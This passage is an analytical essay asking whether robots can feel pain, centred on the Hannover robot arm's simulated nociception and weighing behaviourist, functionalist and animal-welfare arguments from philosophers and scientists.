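Some details that reporters got wrong about the Hannover arm are true of these later machines. The Singapore and Glasgow systems do learn. The Hong Kong skin is a physical object, and BGR explains that its sensors, unlike the simulated Hannover neurons, send pulses more often as the pressure rises. A "pain center" in its circuits fires when the pressure passes a threshold or stays moderately high for long enough, and the robot then pulls its limb away. This is a more capable form of nociception, in the roboticists' sense, but it does not support the claim that a robot feels pain.

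A report can be lively without claiming that a robot feels pain. Łysoń (2026) wrote about a robot hand from China's Southern University of Science and Technology in *Sztuczna skóra zaczyna czuć* ("Artificial skin begins to feel"), an article for the Polish technology site CHIP. Despite the title, Łysoń said at the start that a robot does not feel pain, and later called the reaction programmed. The hand drew back from a needle before it pierced the skin. When the researchers switched the protection off, the hand kept moving and the needle damaged some of its sensors. Kuehn and Haddadin had made no such comparison in 2016. Łysoń also noted, as the 2016 reports did not, that a skin that is too sensitive would make a robot stop work whenever it touched something rough.

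## Whether such a robot could suffer

In October 2016, a writer for IPWatchdog, a website about patents, asked readers, "Would you feel comfortable with torturing a robot that could sense pain?" The writer mentioned the Hannover work among other projects and thought that people would need rules for how to treat robots. The writer also suggested that making a robot evade a stimulus could count as teaching it to "feel pain". The Hannover arm already meets that definition, but meeting it gives no reason to think that torturing the arm would be wrong.

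In the comments, a reader who worked for a robotics company wrote that a robot's behaviour is just a computer program and that software cannot feel pain. Another reader replied that human pain is also an electrical signal, which the brain processes as something bad, and that a robot's hardware could do the same.

At the end of that month, Beth Singler of Cambridge's Faculty of Divinity and the pharmacologist Ewan St John Smith released a 12-minute film on whether robots should feel pain. The Faraday Institute's *Pain in The Machine* (2016) lists it as the winner of a research film award the following year. The University of Cambridge's article *Pain in the machine* points out that cars already avoid obstacles and lift doors stop for fingers, but that this isn't pain because pain involves emotion. It then predicts that "emotionally-literate" robots will surely have rights. This prediction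 is premature, because a robot might recognise and display emotions without having any.

Jacqueline Feldman interviewed both engineers for *Worlds of Pain*, an article in the magazine *Real Life*. She asked Kuehn whether he felt guilty about hurting the robot. He said he had pictured it escaping from a hot object or a sharp nail, and had not thought of himself as hurting it. His wife had asked him, "The poor robot — why do you do that?" Feldman accepted that the arm copies nociception and not pain, but she also described it rising slowly "as if fearful". The arm returns slowly because of a recovery setting that the engineers chose by hand.

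### The argument from behaviour

Kuehn's wife reacted to what she saw, and the simplest argument for robot pain does the same:

1. If something recoils from harm as a creature in pain does, it feels pain.
2. The Hannover arm recoils in that way.
3. So the arm feels pain.

A withdrawal reflex does not prove that a robot feels pain, because people with complete spinal cord injuries can show such reflexes without feeling pain. A flinch may still be some evidence of pain, but people are poor judges of what a robot's flinch means.

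Babayeva and colleagues compared three reflexes for a robot arm, one of which followed data on human reflexes and chose which joints to move according to the place and strength of the touch. On a standard questionnaire, the 15 participants rated the simplest reflex, which always made the same movement, as significantly more human-like than either of the others. When they had to pick the most human-like of the three, it received only one more vote than the reflex modelled on people, and Babayeva and colleagues advise caution about such small differences. A movement can evidently look human without closely copying the human reflex, but the researchers did not ask whether the arm seemed to feel pain.

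People's sympathy for a robot is an unreliable guide to whether it can suffer. Sharkey describes a workshop at which participants refused to "torture and kill" toy robot dinosaurs, although they agreed that the toys felt nothing. In an experiment at Eindhoven University of Technology that Feldman describes, every participant was willing to give a small robot the largest electric shocks, even as it begged them to stop.

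The philosopher John Danaher defends a much more demanding argument from behaviour, which he calls ethical behaviourism. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, he argues that if a robot behaves roughly like a being that people agree has moral status, they should give the robot the same status. He thinks robots can meet this standard, and concludes that some could deserve moral status. Because nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly, people already rely on behaviour when they judge that a dog is in pain, and Danaher thinks they should judge robots the same way. His view does not reduce pain to behaviour.

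The Hannover arm would fail Danaher's test, which requires consistent behaviour. He gives the example of a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. If you see the friend running and jumping the next day, you have reason to think the limp was an act. The arm is similarly inconsistent, because it pulls back from a hot cup but then returns to its old position, and would touch the cup again if someone had left it there. Danaher thinks the threshold for moral status may be fairly low, but he sets it by comparison with animals, and the arm has hardly any behaviour to compare with theirs.

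A robot that behaves as if it is in pain might still feel nothing. In *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, Smids (2020) imagines a robot dog that screams and shrinks away when someone kicks it. When a real dog does this, the best explanation is that it feels pain, but the robot does it because its designers built it to. Danaher had answered a similar objection by pointing out that nobody would deny a child moral status because the child was genetically engineered. Smids can accept this, because he allows that a designed thing might feel pain. He argues only that knowing how it was designed can remove the reason to think it does.

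The Hannover arm's published control law explains its whole withdrawal without mentioning pain. A complete account of nerves and muscles might do the same for a human flinch, but there are other reasons to think that people and dogs feel pain. People can say that they hurt, and dogs share our ancestry and have similar brains. Danaher's view may be closer to this argument than it first appears, since he counts observable brain activity as behaviour, and a robot's control program should probably count too.

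### The argument from function

The second commenter on IPWatchdog was defending something close to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it does. Applied to the arm, the argument is:

1. Pain is whatever state responds to harm and makes its owner protect itself.
2. The controller's "robot pain" responds to harmful contact and makes the arm protect itself.
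3. So "robot pain" is pain.

The second premise is roughly true, although a finger was enough to trigger the severe class. But the first premise may not describe everything that pain does.

In his 1978 essay "Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain", which Real Life quotes, the philosopher Daniel Dennett joked about putting two little men in a computer's "pain center", one of whom beats the other with chains whenever a light goes on. Calling a component a pain center does not explain how it could cause anyone pain. Dennett also noted the common assumption that anyone who believes they are in pain must be right. The arm stores its last pain class, but calling that number a belief would be a stretch. However, pain may not require such a belief, since a newborn baby can presumably feel pain without having beliefs about it.

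People with pain asymbolia know where their pain is, how strong it is and whether it burns or freezes, but they do not mind it. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (Blum and Blum, 2021) describes two forms. Some people show no distress and may giggle when someone pricks them. Others grimace and cry out but do not suffer. This second group seems to meet every condition in the first premise, so detecting harm and reacting to it cannot be enough for suffering.

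A functionalist can respond by adding the missing part to the definition, as Blum and Blum try to do with a mathematical model of a conscious machine. Many processors compete to put a message into a shared memory, which holds one message at a time and broadcasts it to every processor. An extreme pain message shuts out weaker ones, and every processor then spends part of its time searching for a way to relieve the pain. The arm's severe class looks a little like this because it aborts the task, but the arm then goes limp, and nothing in the controller searches for a way to end the "pain".

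Blum and Blum believe that their machine would have feelings, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it without a definition of feeling conscious. They also write that "Current-day robots are pain-asymbolic". That claim is too strong, because people with asymbolia are conscious of a sensation that does not bother them, and there is no evidence that the arm is conscious of anything.

Mandik, in *Robot Pain*, considers what would happen if engineers copied everything that a nervous system does. Suppose that surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that affect the neighbouring cells just as the neurons did. His argument runs:

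1. Replacing the neurons would never stop it from seeming to you that you are in pain.
2. If it seems to you that you are in pain, you are in pain.
3. So the robot left at the end can feel pain.

Mandik compares this with an argument against robot pain, adapted from John Searle's "Chinese room". In the imagined case, Searle has memorised a program for acting as if he were in pain, and doctors have numbed him. He runs the program perfectly, but it never seems to him that he is in pain. By the same reasoning, a robot could run it without being in pain.

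Mandik leans towards the neuron argument. The Searle argument assumes that you are in pain only if it seems to you that you are, and some philosophers reject this because they think pain can be unconscious. That reply does not help much, because Mandik is asking about pain that a robot would consciously suffer. The neuron argument also has a gap in its first premise, because the patient might keep saying "it hurts" while the feeling faded, and nobody watching could tell.

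Neither argument gives a reason to think the Hannover arm feels pain. Mandik's chips reproduce the workings of a whole nervous system that already feels pain, whereas Kuehn and Haddadin imitated a few properties of touch receptors, and only in simulation.

### The criteria used for animals

Fish cannot report pain, so biologists look for signs of it beyond reflexes. In experiments that Sharkey describes, Victoria Braithwaite and Lynne Sneddon injected trout with bee venom, vinegar or harmless salt water, and handled a fourth group without injecting it. The fish that received venom or vinegar behaved as if in distress and reacted differently to changes in their tank. Morphine returned their behaviour to normal. Some scientists still attribute the results to nociception alone.

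Sneddon and colleagues (2014) and Jonathan Birch (2017) proposed criteria for judging whether an animal feels pain. Someone could argue that an animal that meets enough of these criteria probably feels pain, that the robot arm meets enough of them, and that the arm therefore probably feels pain too. The table covers the criteria that Sharkey reports.

| Criterion | Proposed by | The Hannover arm |
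|---|---|---|
| Brain areas that govern motivation, learning and fear process the signals | Sneddon and colleagues | One controller combines the signals, but it has no motivation or fear and does not learn |
| Breathing, heart rate or hormones change | Sneddon and colleagues | No equivalent, unless extra stiffness after repeated blows counts |
| The animal guards, rubs or licks a wound, or limps | Sneddon and colleagues | It pulls away or goes limp, but does not guard the part that took the blow |
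| Painkillers reduce these effects | Sneddon and colleagues | Drugs cannot work on it, though a lower gain would weaken the withdrawal |
| The animal learns to give itself painkillers | Birch | No |
| The animal weighs avoiding harm against other things it wants | Birch | No; fixed thresholds decide, however important the task |
| The animal learns to avoid places where it met harm | Birch | No; it goes back to where it was |

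The arm deserves partial credit for combining its signals in one place and for protecting itself. It is also more than a simple switch, because it reacts more strongly to harder and repeated presses, and its last pain class affects how it recovers. But human withdrawal movements are graded too. In the experiments Babayeva and colleagues used to set their scale, the elbow bent by about 2.3 degrees at three times a person's pain threshold and about 6.5 degrees at four times. A graded reaction is therefore equally consistent with nociception and with pain.

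Some of the arm's failures are only weak evidence that it cannot suffer, because a robot could hardly have hormones or respond to morphine. Lowering the gain is not a fair substitute for a painkiller, because it would change only the movement that the gain controls, whereas morphine changed how the trout dealt with their surroundings. The arm's failure to learn or to weigh one goal against another is stronger evidence, because engineers could build a robot that does both.

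Feng and Zeng's small robot already meets something like the avoidance criterion, since it learns to avoid an object on sight, but that does not make it likely to suffer. Blum and Blum make a similar point about the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises itself. They think the test works reasonably well for animals, but an engineer could easily build a machine that passes it without any self-awareness. So even a robot that met most of the pain criteria would provide weaker evidence of suffering than a fish does, unless its inner workings also suggested that it could suffer.

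### Giving robots the benefit of the doubt

Some philosophers think people can have duties to a being even when they are unsure whether it feels anything. Sharkey reports that Jeff Sebo (2018) considers two principles for such cases. The precautionary principle requires people to treat a being as sentient whenever they are uncertain. Under the expected value principle, they multiply their confidence that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were, so a being with a one-in-ten chance of sentience would count for a tenth as much as if it were certainly sentient. Sebo favours both over a rule that lets people ignore uncertain cases, and concludes that plants and robots could have at least partial moral status. According to Smids, Sebo is less confident about the sentience of a robot lobster than about that of a real lobster that works in the same way, because the real one shares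 our ancestry and physiology.

Sharkey replies that wrongly treating robots as sentient can do harm. People might spend time and money on machines that need no care, or trust a robot with children or old people because they believe it cares about them. These are good reasons not to apply the precautionary principle to every robot. They are weaker objections to the expected value principle, which lets people weigh these harms against a small chance of suffering. For the Hannover arm that chance is tiny, since its design is public and contains nothing that would lead anyone to expect feelings.

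There may still be a reason not to torture robots. Sharkey thinks that people who are allowed to act out cruelty on a machine could become crueller, even if the machine feels nothing.

### Could any robot suffer?

A future robot could work very differently from this arm, but Sharkey doubts that any robot will feel pain, because robots do not have living bodies. A living body continually produces and maintains its own parts, while a robot depends on parts that someone else makes. She thinks this self-maintenance gives rise to needs such as hunger and thirst, and to conscious experience.

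Sharkey may be right that a body must make its own cells in order to feel, but she does not explain why. Danaher challenges the idea by imagining that doctors gradually replace the parts of a person's spouse with artificial ones that work equally well. He finds it most plausible that the spouse would never lose moral status. Sharkey could answer that the spouse's feelings would disappear along with the living cells, but she would then need to say why.

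Asada (2019), in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics*, offers the working hypothesis that a nervous system for pain is a key part of a conscious robot mind. The robot would first experience pain and later learn to share the pain of others. Asada's team has connected touch sensors to Affetto, a robot modelled on a child's head, which responds to touch with facial expressions. In the Science News article *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain*, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio compared this to a robot that smiles when you talk to it. He called it a way for a machine to communicate with a person, which is not the same as having an internal feeling.

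Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019) propose building vulnerable machines that must keep their internal conditions within safe limits to survive. They think something equivalent to feeling could develop in such machines. Like Sharkey, they connect feeling with a body that has to keep itself going, but they think engineers could build such a body. The Hannover arm doesn't fit their proposal. It reacts to contact, but its controller does not monitor the arm's condition and would carry on as before if the arm were slightly damaged.

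Neither proposal has produced a robot that anyone has shown to feel pain, and Sharkey sees no good reason to try to build one. Asada sees a good reason, as do Blum and Blum, because they hope that a robot that can feel pain will have empathy for people. That reason does not apply to Kuehn and Haddadin's project, because a robot can pull its arm away from a hot cup without suffering.
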